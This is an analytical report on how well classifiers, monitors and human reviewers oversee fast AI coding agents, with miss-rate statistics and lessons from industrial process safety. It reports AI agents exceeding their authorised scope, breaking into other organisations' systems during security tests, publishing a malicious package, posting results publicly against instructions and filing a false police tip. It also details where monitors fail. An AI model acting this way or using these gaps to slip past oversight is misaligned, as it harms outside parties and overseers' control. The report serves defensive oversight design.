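The classifier starts with a fast filter that answers only yes or no on whether to block an action. Anthropic instructed it to lean towards blocking. Actions that pass the filter run. Otherwise, a slower check reviews the same material, reasons step by step and makes the final decision. Both stages receive the user's messages and the agent's commands. They don't receive the agent's explanations, because a persuasive one could get a bad action approved, or the output of tools, because attackers can plant instructions there.

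In March 2026, Anthropic published error rates for three sets of actions: 10,000 tool calls from its employees' normal work, 52 real cases in which an agent tried to do more than its user had authorised, and 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data.

| | False alarms in normal work | Misses on the 52 real cases | Misses on synthetic leaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
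| Filter and slower check | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The slower check reduces false alarms from 850 to 40 per 10,000 actions, but it also releases some dangerous actions that the filter had stopped. These account for about six in ten of the dangerous actions that the full system misses on the real cases. An operator who could tolerate many more interruptions could miss fewer dangerous actions by using the filter alone.

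In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as consent. For instance, a user who asks an agent to tidy up a proposed code change has not agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions but found no fix whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

A miss rate of 17% on 52 cases means nine misses, which is too few for a precise estimate. The standard exact method finds the lowest and highest values of $q$ that are reasonably compatible with nine misses. At the lower limit $q_L$, nine or more misses would occur only 2.5% of the time, and at the upper limit $q_U$, nine or fewer would:

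$$\sum_{k=9}^{52}\binom{52}{k}q_L^k(1-q_L)^{52-k}=0.025,\qquad \sum_{k=0}^{9}\binom{52}{k}q_U^k(1-q_U)^{52-k}=0.025$$

The interval for the miss rate runs from about 8% to 30%. If an agent takes 10,000 dangerous actions a year, its overseers could miss anywhere from 800 to 3,000 of them. Narrowing the interval to three percentage points either side of 17% would require about 600 cases.

The interval covers only chance variation. Anthropic found the 52 cases in sessions where an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards. The set therefore excludes actions that nobody noticed, which the classifier may be worse at catching.

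Anthropic later had Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, insert synthetic attacks into records of real coding work. Apollo shared the successful ones, and Anthropic responded mainly by giving the classifier more information about the environment it protects. Apollo then tested the classifier again, partly on attacks Anthropic had never seen. The miss rate across all the attacks fell from 12% to 7%. On the unseen attacks, the classifier caught about half of those it had missed before, but missed about 2% of those it had caught before. The improvement seems to extend beyond the attacks Apollo shared, but the 7% is not an estimate of the miss rate in ordinary work. The figures of 17% in March and 11% in August don't show progress either, because the two sets of actions were so different.

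### When the user's instructions are ambiguous

Researchers outside Anthropic have found much higher miss rates. For *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) wrote 128 requests for tasks such as cancelling jobs and deleting old files, each with a clear goal but unclear targets, reach or level of risk. The classifier missed 70% of the out-of-scope actions it examined. Auto mode as a whole missed more, 81%, because agents made some of the changes through project file edits, which the classifier does not check. By the formula for unchecked tiers, these two rates imply that about 36% of the out-of-scope actions bypassed the classifier.

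In *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) used the same requests to test newer versions of three products. They then added to each request a sentence stating which objects the agent could change, and had the checkers judge the same actions again.

| Product | Misses while the agent worked | Misses when judged again, original request | Misses with the scope stated |
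|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 54% (13 of 24) | 67% | 8% |
| Codex (OpenAI) | 93% (78 of 84) | 92% | 20–26% |
| Qwen Code (Alibaba) | 80% (28 of 35) | 80% | 20% |

Claude Code's checker judged the same 24 actions three times under the original requests and missed 13, 10 and 16 of them. With a sample this small, a single run can be misleading, and the choice of cases could skew the result further.

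Of the 143 out-of-scope actions, 132 broke rules that appeared neither in the user's request nor in anything the agent's tools had returned. For example, a request to delete old files did not mention that colleagues' files were off limits. A human reviewer with the same information could not have known these rules either. Stating the scope also reduced wrongly blocked actions, to 2% or 3% for all three products. When the agents repeated the tasks with the scope stated, they attempted no out-of-scope actions in 384 runs. Adding a sentence that states the scope can therefore lower the dangerous fraction $f$ as well as $q$.

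Together with the 39% rejection rate for plans, this suggests that people are most useful before the work starts, when they can set limits for a checker to enforce. It is not yet clear that they would set good limits. Yang and colleagues took their scope statements from the benchmark's answer key, so the statements were always complete and correct. When Yan asked 35 participants to write standing rules for the simulated assistant, they chose "ask me" for 114 of 140 rules. They then approved 67% of the overreaching actions that came back to them under those rules. In another group, a model flagged all seven overreaching actions for review, and participants approved 46% of them.

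An overseer who looks only at the command cannot detect some kinds of harm. Wu and colleagues hid destructive code inside tools that the user had asked the agent to run. They then ran each command in an isolated copy of the workspace and had a checker judge the resulting changes. With this method, 7.8% of the dangerous tasks ended in harm, compared with at least 35% for each of the six existing systems they tested. One of the six was auto mode, but they ran it with a different company's model as the classifier.

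### Human error in control rooms

Swain and Guttmann (1980) drafted the *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis With Emphasis on Nuclear Power Plant Applications* to help nuclear engineers estimate human error. In human reliability analysis, analysts assign each task a human error probability, the counterpart of $q$, and adjust it for conditions such as stress, poor displays or lack of time.

These methods can't replace a measurement. The NRC, the US nuclear regulator, notes that they rest on different assumptions and often give different results. Its researchers compared one method's predictions with plant operators' results in simulator exams, where the operators failed 45 of 4,071 critical tasks, or 1.1%. The researchers warn against applying this rate to real accidents, but it is still very different from 86%. The operators were trained for these tasks and knew they would be tested on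 them, whereas Anthropic's testers met one dangerous command among dozens of routine ones. Anthropic still recommends that users review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves, which makes sense if the review is more like the exam than the coding session.

HSE's British guidance, *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions*, says that if a company relies on an alarm and the operator's response to reduce the risk of a major accident, it should manage that alarm more strictly than a general one, with extra documentation, training and testing. If the company claims that the alarm and response reduce the risk by a factor of more than ten (a PFD below 0.1), it also has to meet the standards for a full safety instrumented system. The example overseer's PFD of 0.1 is therefore the lowest a company can assume without meeting those standards.

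People detect less the longer they keep watch, an effect psychologists call the vigilance decrement. *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking* (Radpour, 2026) argues that even a mediocre AI checker can add safety because it does not tire. In Anthropic's study, the classifier's catch rate stayed steady, which supports the claim that AI checkers do not tire.

Plant engineers also limit how many alarms an operator receives. Chemical Processing's *How Many Alarms Can an Operator Handle?* gives 1999 guidelines from EEMUA, a British users' association. Operators should ideally receive less than one alarm every ten minutes. Two are manageable, and five are probably too many. Later standards also set the long-term limit at two every ten minutes, or 12 an hour, according to Chemical Engineering. Many control rooms exceed it. In a survey of 37 operator consoles for *Achieving Effective Alarm System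 Performance* (2005), about a third met the ideal and another quarter were in the manageable range.

Alarms arrive in bursts when something goes wrong at a plant. In an alarm flood, they arrive faster than operators can manage effectively. The Institution of Chemical Engineers gives the example of more than ten alarms in ten minutes.

A flood of alarms contributed to an explosion at the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, on 24 July 1994. That morning, an electrical storm disturbed several units, and staff shut most of them down but kept the catalytic cracker running. The control system showed one of the cracker's valves as open when it was closed, so pumps kept pushing flammable liquid into a vessel with no working outlet. The liquid eventually escaped through the pressure relief system into the flare line and broke a pipe there. About 20 tonnes of hydrocarbons leaked out and exploded.

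According to HSE's *Why is alarm management an issue?*, staff at the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven faced a barrage of alarms for the five hours before the explosion. Investigators conclude in HSE's *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven* that the number of alarms made the operators' response less effective, and that the control screens gave them no overview of the process. They also blame poor maintenance, a modification that nobody had properly assessed and the attempt to keep the unit running.

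Some safety calculations ignore this effect. According to a vendor's paper from Digital Refining, some plants assume an unrealistic failure probability for operators, especially where alarm rates exceed the manageable maximum. A company would make the same mistake if it measured $q$ with a reviewer who saw five prompts an hour and then applied the result to one who saw 500.

### How the miss probability grows with workload

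If a tenth of the example agent's actions need approval, a reviewer sees 5 prompts an hour at human pace. At 2.4 times that pace, the rate reaches the alarm guideline of 12 an hour. A reviewer can probably handle more prompts than alarms, since most prompts need only a quick yes and most alarms call for some action, but there is still a limit.

A simple model shows what happens beyond that limit. Suppose a reviewer can read $C$ prompts an hour with care and misses a fraction $q_0$ of the dangerous ones. When prompts arrive faster than this, at a rate $r$, the reviewer clicks through the rest and misses a larger fraction, $q_1$, of the dangerous ones among those. For $r > C$,

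$$q(r) = q_0\,\frac{C}{r} + q_1\left(1-\frac{C}{r}\right)$$

The table uses $q_0 = 0.1$ from the running example and $q_1 = 0.95$ from the testers who had seen 50 or more prompts. It sets $C$ at 50 an hour, which is well above the alarm guideline but about half the pace of Hossain and colleagues' volunteers when they had the full evidence to read. It also assumes that all the prompts arrive during the reviewer's working hours and that one miss in 1,000 causes serious harm.

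| Speedup | Prompts an hour | Miss probability | Dangerous actions missed a year | The same if $q$ stayed at 0.1 | Yearly chance of serious harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 0.10 | 1 | 1 | 0.1% |
| 10 | 50 | 0.10 | 10 | 10 | 1% |
| 20 | 100 | 0.53 | 105 | 20 | 10% |
| 100 | 500 | 0.87 | 865 | 100 | 58% |
| 1,000 | 5,000 | 0.94 | 9,415 | 1,000 | Over 99.9% |

When the speedup doubles from 10 to 20, the reviewer misses more than ten times as many dangerous actions. At much higher speeds, misses again grow roughly in proportion to speed, because $q$ is already close to its maximum. The last row understates how many dangerous actions the reviewer would miss. Nobody can click through 5,000 prompts an hour, so in practice the reviewer would switch the prompts off and miss them all.

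Workload adds more to the risk when the reviewer was careful at the start. A reviewer who starts with a $q$ of 0.1 can come to miss about ten times as many dangerous actions. Anthropic's testers started at about 0.83, so they had little room to get worse, and their rise to 0.95 increases the number of misses by only 14%. An operator who has measured a low $q$ at human pace therefore risks the largest proportional increase in misses by speeding up the agent. The model's sharp limit is a simplification, and Anthropic's data can't confirm it, because the company reported how many prompts testers had already seen but not how fast the prompts arrived.

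An automated classifier avoids most of this problem. If its miss probability stays at 0.11, the number of dangerous actions it misses grows in proportion to speed, from about 11 a year at a speedup of 10 to 1,100 at a speedup of 1,000. But people still have to take over at times, because Claude Code returns to manual approval after three blocks in a row or twenty in one session. With false alarms on 0.4% of checked actions, even an agent that never attempted anything dangerous would reach twenty blocks after about 5,000 checks, which would take 1,000 hours at human pace and 10 hours at a hundred times that pace. The person who then takes over has probably not been following the work closely. Even early in their sessions, Anthropic's testers caught only about one dangerous command in six.

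## Checking whether oversight can act before the harm is done

An overseer can recognise a dangerous action too late to prevent the harm, for example when a warning comes after money has left an account. The faster an agent works, the more it can do before anyone reacts.

### Process safety time

Engineers call the time between the start of a dangerous event and the harm the process safety time. On a chemical plant it might be the few minutes between a cooling pump stopping and a vessel bursting. A safety function has to detect the event, decide what to do and carry out the decision, all within that time:

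$$T_{\text{detect}} + T_{\text{decide}} + T_{\text{act}} < T_{\text{safe}}$$

Designers often allow the safety function only half of the process safety time, to leave a margin. The blade in the IEC's example has one second to stop after someone lifts the cover, and a riser valve typically has 60 seconds to close.

The time overseers have to prevent harm starts when an AI agent takes a dangerous action and ends when the harm is done. A misleading email does harm when someone reads it. A company may be able to recall a mistaken payment until the bank settles it, and restore a deleted file until the last backup expires. A published password is safe only until a stranger copies it, which could take seconds or weeks.

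Catching an action too late counts as a miss. If an overseer never notices a fraction $q_d$ of dangerous actions, and notices a share $\ell$ of the others too late, its miss probability is

$$q = q_d + (1-q_d)\,\ell$$

With $q_d = 0.1$ and $\ell = 0.4$, $q$ is 0.46. At a thousandfold speedup, the example agent makes 10,000 demands a year, and this overseer would fail to stop 4,600 of them before they did harm. If we tested only whether the overseer eventually raised an alarm, we would estimate 1,000 failures.

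Some process safety times shrink as the agent speeds up. A bank takes as long to settle a payment from a fast agent as from a slow one, but harm that builds up through the agent's own steps arrives sooner. Suppose lasting damage takes 100 further actions after the first dangerous one. At 50 actions an hour, overseers have two hours to intervene. If a single copy of the agent works 1,000 times as fast, they have about seven seconds. If the speedup comes from running 1,000 copies at 50 actions an hour each, they still have two hours to stop any one copy, though they may have to deal with several at once.

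### Review before, during and after a run

| When the review happens | Harm it can prevent | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Before each action | Any harm, including the irreversible | The agent has to wait, and a harmful sequence can consist of harmless-looking steps |
| During the run | Harm that builds up over several actions, and repeats of a mistake | The first dangerous action has already run |
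| After the run | Harm that takes effect slowly or that staff can undo, and similar harm in later runs | The whole run has already happened |

Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents* defines real-time failure detection as automated monitoring that follows an agent's behaviour as it unfolds and either halts the agent or alerts a person. The need for it is greater when the stakes are higher, when the agent's actions are harder to undo, and when the agent has more freedom, for instance to choose its own tools. The paper recommends using several checks at different stages because no single one will catch every failure. Monitoring can cost about as much as running the agent, and a badly tuned monitor may send people more alerts than they can handle.

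Partnership on AI lists payments, deletions, overwritten data and sent messages as irreversible. In practice, whether an action can be reversed also depends on where it is taken. A company can restore a deleted file, for example, only if it keeps backups and tests them.

The classifier in Claude Code's auto mode reviews actions before they run. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a monitor that operates while the agent is working. OpenAI had paused internal access to a model built to work alone for very long periods, after it took unwanted actions that earlier tests had not predicted. The company then built the monitor to follow the whole sequence of actions, because steps that each look acceptable can together lead to something nobody would approve. The monitor can pause a session and alert the user, who can resume it if the alarm was false.

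To test the new safeguards, OpenAI replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions than before, and the company judged all the remaining misses low in severity. The model doesn't always act the same way in a replay, so the result is only a rough guide. Letting users resume a session also brings back approval fatigue.

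Even a quick response can come too late if the harm is disclosure. The same model once posted its results on a public code-sharing site, although its user had told it to post them only on an internal channel. OpenAI quickly closed the posting, but other researchers had already seen it, and six successive record-setting entries in a public contest cited it. This disclosure was benign, but if the posting had contained customers' records, closing it would not have undone the disclosure.

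### Half an hour after the session ends

OpenAI also has a monitor that reviews its internal coding agents after they finish. *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (Tarre, 2026) reports that the monitor examined tens of millions of sessions in its first five months and covered more than 99.9% of the traffic. It reads the agent's messages, reasoning and actions within 30 minutes of a session ending, grades the severity of anything suspicious and alerts staff. About 1,000 sessions triggered moderate alerts, fewer than one in 10,000, and many of those came from OpenAI staff testing the system. None of the real sessions reached the highest severity level.

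The monitor flagged every incident that employees had independently reported, and some they had not. Tarre adds that OpenAI cannot yet confidently measure how much the monitor misses in real traffic. The low number of alerts is therefore only weak evidence that dangerous actions are rare.

Half an hour is quick for a human investigation. In the running example, an agent working at human pace takes 25 actions in that time, and one working a thousand times faster takes 25,000. The next table shows the same calculation for other delays, assuming that the agent works 2,000 hours a year and that one action in 10,000 is dangerous.

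| Delay before review | Actions at human pace | Actions at 1,000 times the pace | Dangerous actions at 1,000 times the pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 seconds | 0.03 | 28 | 0.003 |
| 1 minute | 0.8 | 833 | 0.08 |
| 30 minutes | 25 | 25,000 | 2.5 |
| 34.5 hours | 1,725 | 1.7 million | 170 |

At a thousandfold speedup, the chance of at least one dangerous action in the half hour is 92%, compared with 0.25% at human pace. If the agent ran day and night to reach the same yearly total of actions, it would perform about 5,700 in half an hour, and the chance would be 43%.

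In the last row, the monitor's 30 minutes start when the session ends, so the first action in a 34-hour session isn't reviewed until 34.5 hours later. An operator who relies on this kind of monitor has to limit session length as well as the monitor's delay, or have the monitor review long sessions in instalments.

Tarre reports that OpenAI sees value in cutting the delay further and that this could eventually allow checks before actions run. Until then, the monitor's high coverage and short delay make it useful for finding patterns and improving safeguards, but it cannot prevent a payment or deletion that takes effect immediately.

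### How long discovery took in 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that their models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The dates both companies later published show how long oversight took when it depended on someone checking the records.

| Incident | Began | Company discovered it | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI models reach Hugging Face's systems | 8 July | 19 July | 11 days |
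| Earliest of Anthropic's first three incidents | April | 24 July | About three months |
| Anthropic's fourth incident | January | August | About seven months |
| False police tip from an Anthropic model | 18 July | By 7 October | Up to 81 days |

Between 11 and 13 July, the agents compromised parts of the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI detected suspicious activity on its own side on 19 July and began to contain it on 20 July.

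Hugging Face's timeline describes thousands of small decisions "executed at machine speed". Its investigators recovered about 17,600 actions over four and a half days, or about 163 an hour. That average is only about three times the human pace in the running example, though the agents may have worked in bursts and the investigators may not have recovered every action. A short process safety time doesn't explain why the agents ran for more than a week without anyone at OpenAI stopping them.

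An earlier episode at OpenAI shows that deciding to stop agents can take longer than detecting their activity. On 27 June, a security tool raised an alert about agents in the company's research environment, one day after they had compromised an internal service. Responders traced the activity to a cybersecurity test, but on-call staff advised them that they did not need to stop it. The activity continued until the service failed on 4 July. After another alert the next day, staff investigated again and took the service offline. Detection had taken about a day, and the decision to stop had taken eight more. OpenAI acknowledges that some early signals could have led to an earlier response.

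Nobody at Anthropic was looking for incidents in its cybersecurity tests, though a search that took about a day had been possible for months. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company began reviewing its records on 23 July, after OpenAI's disclosure, and stopped all its cybersecurity tests the same day. It found all three incidents the next day and notified the affected organisations on 27 July. The two organisations it could reach had not noticed anything.

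That first search covered 141,006 test runs but missed a set of records. In August, Anthropic found the fourth incident in those records, and it then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts. Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that an initial scan picked out and found no other incident as severe. A person who spent one minute on each of those 9.2 million would need about 77 working years, so at this scale people can read only what an automated search selects.

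The runs in these incidents lasted between about 10 and 34 hours, long enough for someone to intervene if a monitor had raised an alarm partway through. In some cases the time available was much shorter. One model published a malicious software package that stayed online for about an hour, during which 15 outside systems downloaded and ran it. A review half an hour after publication might have spared some of those systems, but waiting until half an hour after the run ended could have been too late for all of them.

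The false police tip did less damage but also took a long time to come to light. On 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 was doing practice tasks on randomly selected web pages when it submitted a false tip about an unsolved murder to Philadelphia police. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police did not know about it until Anthropic told them on 7 October. They then found that the website had marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it. A spam filter unrelated to Anthropic's oversight probably prevented the harm.

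Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes the real-world impact of this and similar cases as minimal. The police called Anthropic's two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026). If the filter had let the tip through, detectives could have spent weeks on a false lead before anyone corrected it.

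Anthropic had monitored some high-risk tests in real time but generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts afterwards. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) announces a classifier that watches for attempts to leave a test environment and for unexpected internet access. The classifier blocks any action it flags before the action runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic added a similar classifier to its riskier training environments and asked outside testers to monitor continuously too.

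When Anthropic tried its monitors on the records of the incidents, the new live monitors reliably caught the behaviour. The auto-mode classifiers would have blocked two of the first three incidents, and a new set of after-the-fact monitors would have missed one. Anthropic built the live monitors after learning of these incidents, so the result is not a fair test of how well they would catch unfamiliar behaviour. The company has since also taken a step that removes the hazard instead of speeding up the response to it. Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic has turned off live internet access for all its internal tests until it confirms that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour.

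### Knight Capital and market circuit breakers

Financial markets had to deal with machine-speed harm much earlier. Knight Capital lost 440 million dollars on 1 August 2012, when it started using new software that a technician had failed to copy to one of eight servers. When the market opened, old code on that server began sending orders without tracking whether customers' orders had already been filled. The US Securities and Exchange Commission later found that the firm sent more than 4 million orders in 45 minutes, or about 1,500 a second, while trying to fill 212 customer orders.

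Before the market opened, Knight's systems sent staff 97 automatic emails that mentioned an error, but nobody had designed these emails as alerts and staff did not generally read them. Once trading began, staff tried to find the fault while the system kept running. They removed the new software from the seven servers where it was working correctly, which made the problem worse.

Knight lost roughly $10 million for each minute of trading. If the losses had grown evenly, an automatic halt after one minute would have prevented about 98% of them. The firm had set limits on its positions and capital, but it had no control to stop the faulty orders when it exceeded those limits. A simple, enforced limit on total exposure would have stopped the orders without anyone needing to understand the software error.

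Exchanges use such limits for whole markets. In the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, US share prices fell steeply within minutes. An automatic mechanism at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange then paused trading in a major stock-index future for five seconds. Selling pressure eased and prices began to recover soon afterwards. The pause was too short for people to confer, but it gave other traders and their programs time to return with offers to buy.

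Under current US rules, trading halts for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 share index falls 7% from the previous day's close. A 13% fall halts it for another 15 minutes, and a 20% fall closes the market for the day. The two shorter halts do not apply late in the afternoon. Exchanges used the 7% halt four times in March 2020. The rules fix the decision in advance, so the only delay is the time a computer needs to compare two numbers.

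An AI agent's operator can't measure danger directly, but can count deletions, payments, messages to outsiders, new accounts and blocked actions. A circuit breaker might halt an agent that deletes more than 50 files in a minute, whatever the reason. This would quickly stop a runaway clean-up but would not prevent the leak of a single password, so the operator would still need checks on individual actions.

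### Safe states and dangerous halts

A safe state is a condition in which equipment can remain without causing harm. For the blade under its cover, this means the power is off and the brake is on. Designers usually make a loss of power or signal trigger the safe state, so that a cut wire stops the machine. Carrone calls this principle "de-energize-to-trip".

An operator can apply the same principle to an agent by giving it permissions that expire after a minute unless the monitor renews them. If the monitor crashes, the agent soon loses access and stops, so everyone notices a fault that would otherwise have been latent. At a thousandfold speedup, the agent could still take up to 833 actions before its permissions expired, so a fast agent would need a shorter expiry time.

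Carrone warns against trying to correct a fault while the system keeps running, because the system can end up in a state nobody understands. For instance, a program that keeps queuing work while a network is down may fill its disks, disrupt other systems and have hours of backlog to clear when the network returns. Carrone recommends limiting recovery attempts, for example to three, and alerting people who can fix the problem.

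Stopping a system can also cause an accident. On the first flight of the Ariane 5 rocket in 1996, the computer that tracked the rocket's orientation shut down because a number was too large for its software. The backup computer, running the same software, had already shut down. The main computer then treated diagnostic data as flight data and swung the engine nozzles to their limits. The rocket veered off course and broke up about 39 seconds after the start of the flight sequence. The shutdown would have been harmless on a test bench, but switching off a rocket's guidance in flight does not make it safe.

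Market halts can backfire too. In January 2016, China introduced a circuit breaker that paused trading for 15 minutes after a 5% fall and closed the market after a 7% fall. It closed the market on two of its first four days, and regulators then suspended it. Many observers thought investors had rushed to sell before a halt could stop them from selling. The US thresholds are further apart, so prices have more room to settle after the first pause.

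An agent that drafts code can usually stop safely at any moment. But stopping an agent halfway through moving a database may leave new orders on one server and old ones on another, and stopping one that controls a building's cooling may leave the temperature uncontrolled. For such tasks, the operator has to decide beforehand how the agent will stop safely. The database agent might finish or reverse its current step first, and the cooling agent might hand over to a simple thermostat. The time a safe stop takes is part of $T_{\text{act}}$.

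False alarms limit how many agents each alarm can reasonably halt. Suppose an agent fleet takes 50,000 actions an hour, and a classifier checks a tenth of them and wrongly blocks 0.4% of those it checks, producing 20 false alarms an hour. If each one halted all the agents for 15 minutes, the fleet would hardly ever run. Pausing only the copy that raised the alarm loses much less working time, but leaves the others free to repeat the same mistake. A reasonable compromise is to pause one copy after a single alarm and the whole fleet after several similar alarms within a few minutes.

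### Holding periods and rate limits

Operators can lengthen the process safety time instead of speeding up the overseer. An email system can keep messages in an outbox for an hour, an accounts department can release payments in a daily batch, and a storage system can keep deleted files for 30 days. If the hold lasts longer than the review, a reviewer can still prevent the harm after the agent has acted.

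The agent can often carry on with other work during a hold, so a hold may delay it less than a request for approval would. But some tasks need the result at once. For example, if an agent has to send a customer a login code, holding the code for an hour would make it useless.

Someone or something also has to check the held actions. In Anthropic's autonomy study, 0.8% of sampled tool calls appeared irreversible. At that rate, an agent taking 50,000 actions an hour would have 400 held every hour. A reviewer who can read 50 an hour with care would fall behind, so an automated monitor would have to review most of them. If the hold expired after an hour, actions would go ahead unchecked whenever the monitor was slow or broken. It is safer to release an action only after the monitor has approved it.

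Rate limits reduce the number of actions an agent can take before a review. If the operator accepts at most $K$ unreviewed actions and a review takes $T$ hours, the agent's rate has to satisfy

$$r \leq \frac{K}{T}$$

With a limit of $K = 25$ unreviewed actions and a half-hour delay, an agent can take at most 50 actions an hour, which is human pace. To run the agent a thousand times faster under the same limit, the operator would have to cut the delay to 1.8 seconds. No person can review an action that quickly, so an automated monitor has to make the first decision.

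Slowing every action would give up most of the benefit of a fast agent, and few actions need it. An operator can let an agent read files at full speed and limit only its payments, deletions and outgoing messages. If agents can make at most ten payments an hour of up to 1,000 dollars each, and staff need two hours to notice and stop a fault, the most they can lose is 20,000 dollars. The limit has to apply to the whole fleet, because 1,000 copies with separate limits could lose 20 million dollars in that time.

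Unlike a monitor, a rate limit does not have to detect dangerous actions, so it works even on kinds of harm nobody foresaw. It does little when a single action can cause a disaster. For those actions, the operator needs to require approval in advance or withhold permission.

### Human oversight under EU law

EU law may also limit how late a review can come. Article 14 of the AI Act requires that people can effectively oversee high-risk AI systems while they are in use. Overseers must be able to override or reverse a system's output, and to interrupt the system with a stop button or similar procedure that halts it in a safe state.

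Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026) write in *AI Agents Under EU Law* that the EU AI Act has no separate category for agents, but that agents meet its definition of an AI system. They argue that any technical standard for applying Article 14 to an agent must deal with the gap in oversight that opens when the agent carries out many steps without approval.

This reasoning implies that reviewing irreversible actions afterward is not enough. A person who reads the log half an hour later cannot reverse a payment that the bank has settled or withdraw a rejection that a job applicant has read. Pressing the stop button then would prevent only later actions. To give the overseer control over an irreversible action, the company would have to check it beforehand or hold it until someone could intervene.

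Article 14 scales oversight to the system's risk, its autonomy and the context of its use, so a company could argue that it does not require a person to approve every action. A regulator might accept an automated blocker together with a person who sets its limits and can halt the agent. But the article is about oversight by people, and if the blocker makes every decision within two seconds and the person sees only the results, it is doubtful that the person is overseeing the irreversible actions at all. Nannini and colleagues point out that, as of early 2026, the EU's AI Office had published no guidance specifically on agents.

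The requirement also covers only some agents. Agents that rank job applicants or assess people's creditworthiness are high-risk under the Act, whereas coding agents are usually subject to lighter requirements. Many of the fastest agents may therefore fall outside Article 14, even though their mistakes can be just as hard to undo. Nannini and colleagues conclude that a provider's first task is to list everything its agent can do to the outside world, along with the systems, data and people affected. An operator could use the same list to estimate a process safety time for each kind of action.

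## Combining several overseers that may fail together

An operator whose overseer misses too much can add a second overseer. Chemical plants also use several safeguards together. A reactor may have a cooling controller, an alarm that alerts staff, an automatic shutdown and a relief valve. Engineers call each of these a layer of protection, and the vessel bursts only if every layer fails.

The Health and Safety Laboratory (2016), part of Britain's HSE, describes layer of protection analysis as a way to weigh a hazard against the measures that reduce it. The analyst estimates how often harm would occur with every layer in place and compares the result with a target. For $D$ demands a year and layers with miss probabilities $q_1, q_2, \dots, q_n$, the simplest estimate is

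$$\text{dangerous actions let through per year} = D \times q_1 \times q_2 \times \dots \times q_n$$

At 10,000 demands a year, one overseer with a miss probability of 0.1 lets through 1,000 dangerous actions. A second overseer of the same quality would reduce that to 100 and a third to 10, but only if the overseers fail independently. The method therefore requires independent layers. *Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems* (Hauge, Hoem and colleagues, 2015) reports that Norwegian offshore regulations also require "sufficient independence" wherever a company needs more than one barrier.

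### Shared causes and the beta factor

The chance that two overseers both miss a dangerous action is always

$$q_{\text{both}} = q_1 \times P(\text{second misses} \mid \text{first missed})$$

where the last factor is the second overseer's miss probability on the actions that got past the first. It equals $q_2$ only if the second overseer does as well on those actions as on all the others. If the first overseer's misses are mostly hard cases, the second will probably do worse on them.

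A common-cause failure occurs when one cause defeats several safeguards. Rausand's lecture slides, *Common Cause Failures*, divide such a cause into a root cause, which explains why one item failed, and a coupling factor, which explains why others failed with it. To find coupling factors, engineers look for what the items share, such as design, software, maintenance staff, procedures or location. For example, two pressure sensors may connect to a vessel through the same small pipe, so solids that plug the pipe will keep both from measuring the pressure. Similarly, two AI monitors that rely on the same log will both miss what a script did if the log leaves it out. They could also fail together if they run on the same cloud service or follow instructions that contain the same mistake.

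The usual way to put a number on this is the beta-factor model. It assumes that a fraction $\beta$ of each component's failures comes from causes that disable all the components together, while the rest are independent. Engineers apply the split to failure rates, but it works for miss probabilities too. For two overseers that each miss a fraction $q$,

$$q_{\text{both}} \approx \beta q + \left[(1-\beta)\,q\right]^2$$

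Suppose two overseers each miss 1% of dangerous actions. If their misses are independent, 0.01% of dangerous actions get past both. If a tenth of each overseer's misses come from a cause that makes both fail together, that shared cause alone lets 0.1% through, and independent misses bring the total to about 0.108%.

| Share of misses with a common cause ($\beta$) | Both overseers miss | Let through per year at 10,000 demands |
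|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01% | 1 |
| 5% | 0.06% | 6 |
| 10% | 0.11% | 11 |
| 20% | 0.21% | 21 |
| 100% | 1% | 100 |

With $\beta$ at 10%, a third overseer exposed to the same common cause would reduce the yearly number only from 10.8 to 10.0, because the shared misses get past all three. The operator would gain more by finding and removing that cause.

Plant engineers have tended to assume values of $\beta$ that are too low. Hauge and colleagues reviewed about 12,000 maintenance notifications from six oil and gas installations and recommended values between 11% and 20%, depending on the equipment, whereas a 2013 industry handbook had used 5% to 7%. For shutdown valves, including riser valves, the recommended value rose from 5% to 12%. The rates differed widely between installations, and some had no common-cause failures in certain equipment groups. An operator of AI agents therefore has to measure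 how often its own overseers fail together, by giving them the same dangerous actions and recording each overseer's verdict.

### A person and a classifier judging the same commands

Anthropic's study of 1,053 testers allows this calculation because the classifier judged the same dangerous commands that the testers saw. Anthropic reports how many commands the testers and the classifier each caught in total, and how many each caught alone. Subtraction then gives the number that both caught and the number that both missed.

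| | Tester caught it | Tester missed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier caught it | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Classifier missed it | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

The classifier alone missed 11.0% of the commands. If either overseer could block a command, the pair would have missed 110, or 10.4%. At 10,000 such commands a year, adding the tester to the classifier would lower the number of misses from about 1,100 to about 1,045, while adding the classifier to the tester would cut the miss rate from 86% to 10.4%.

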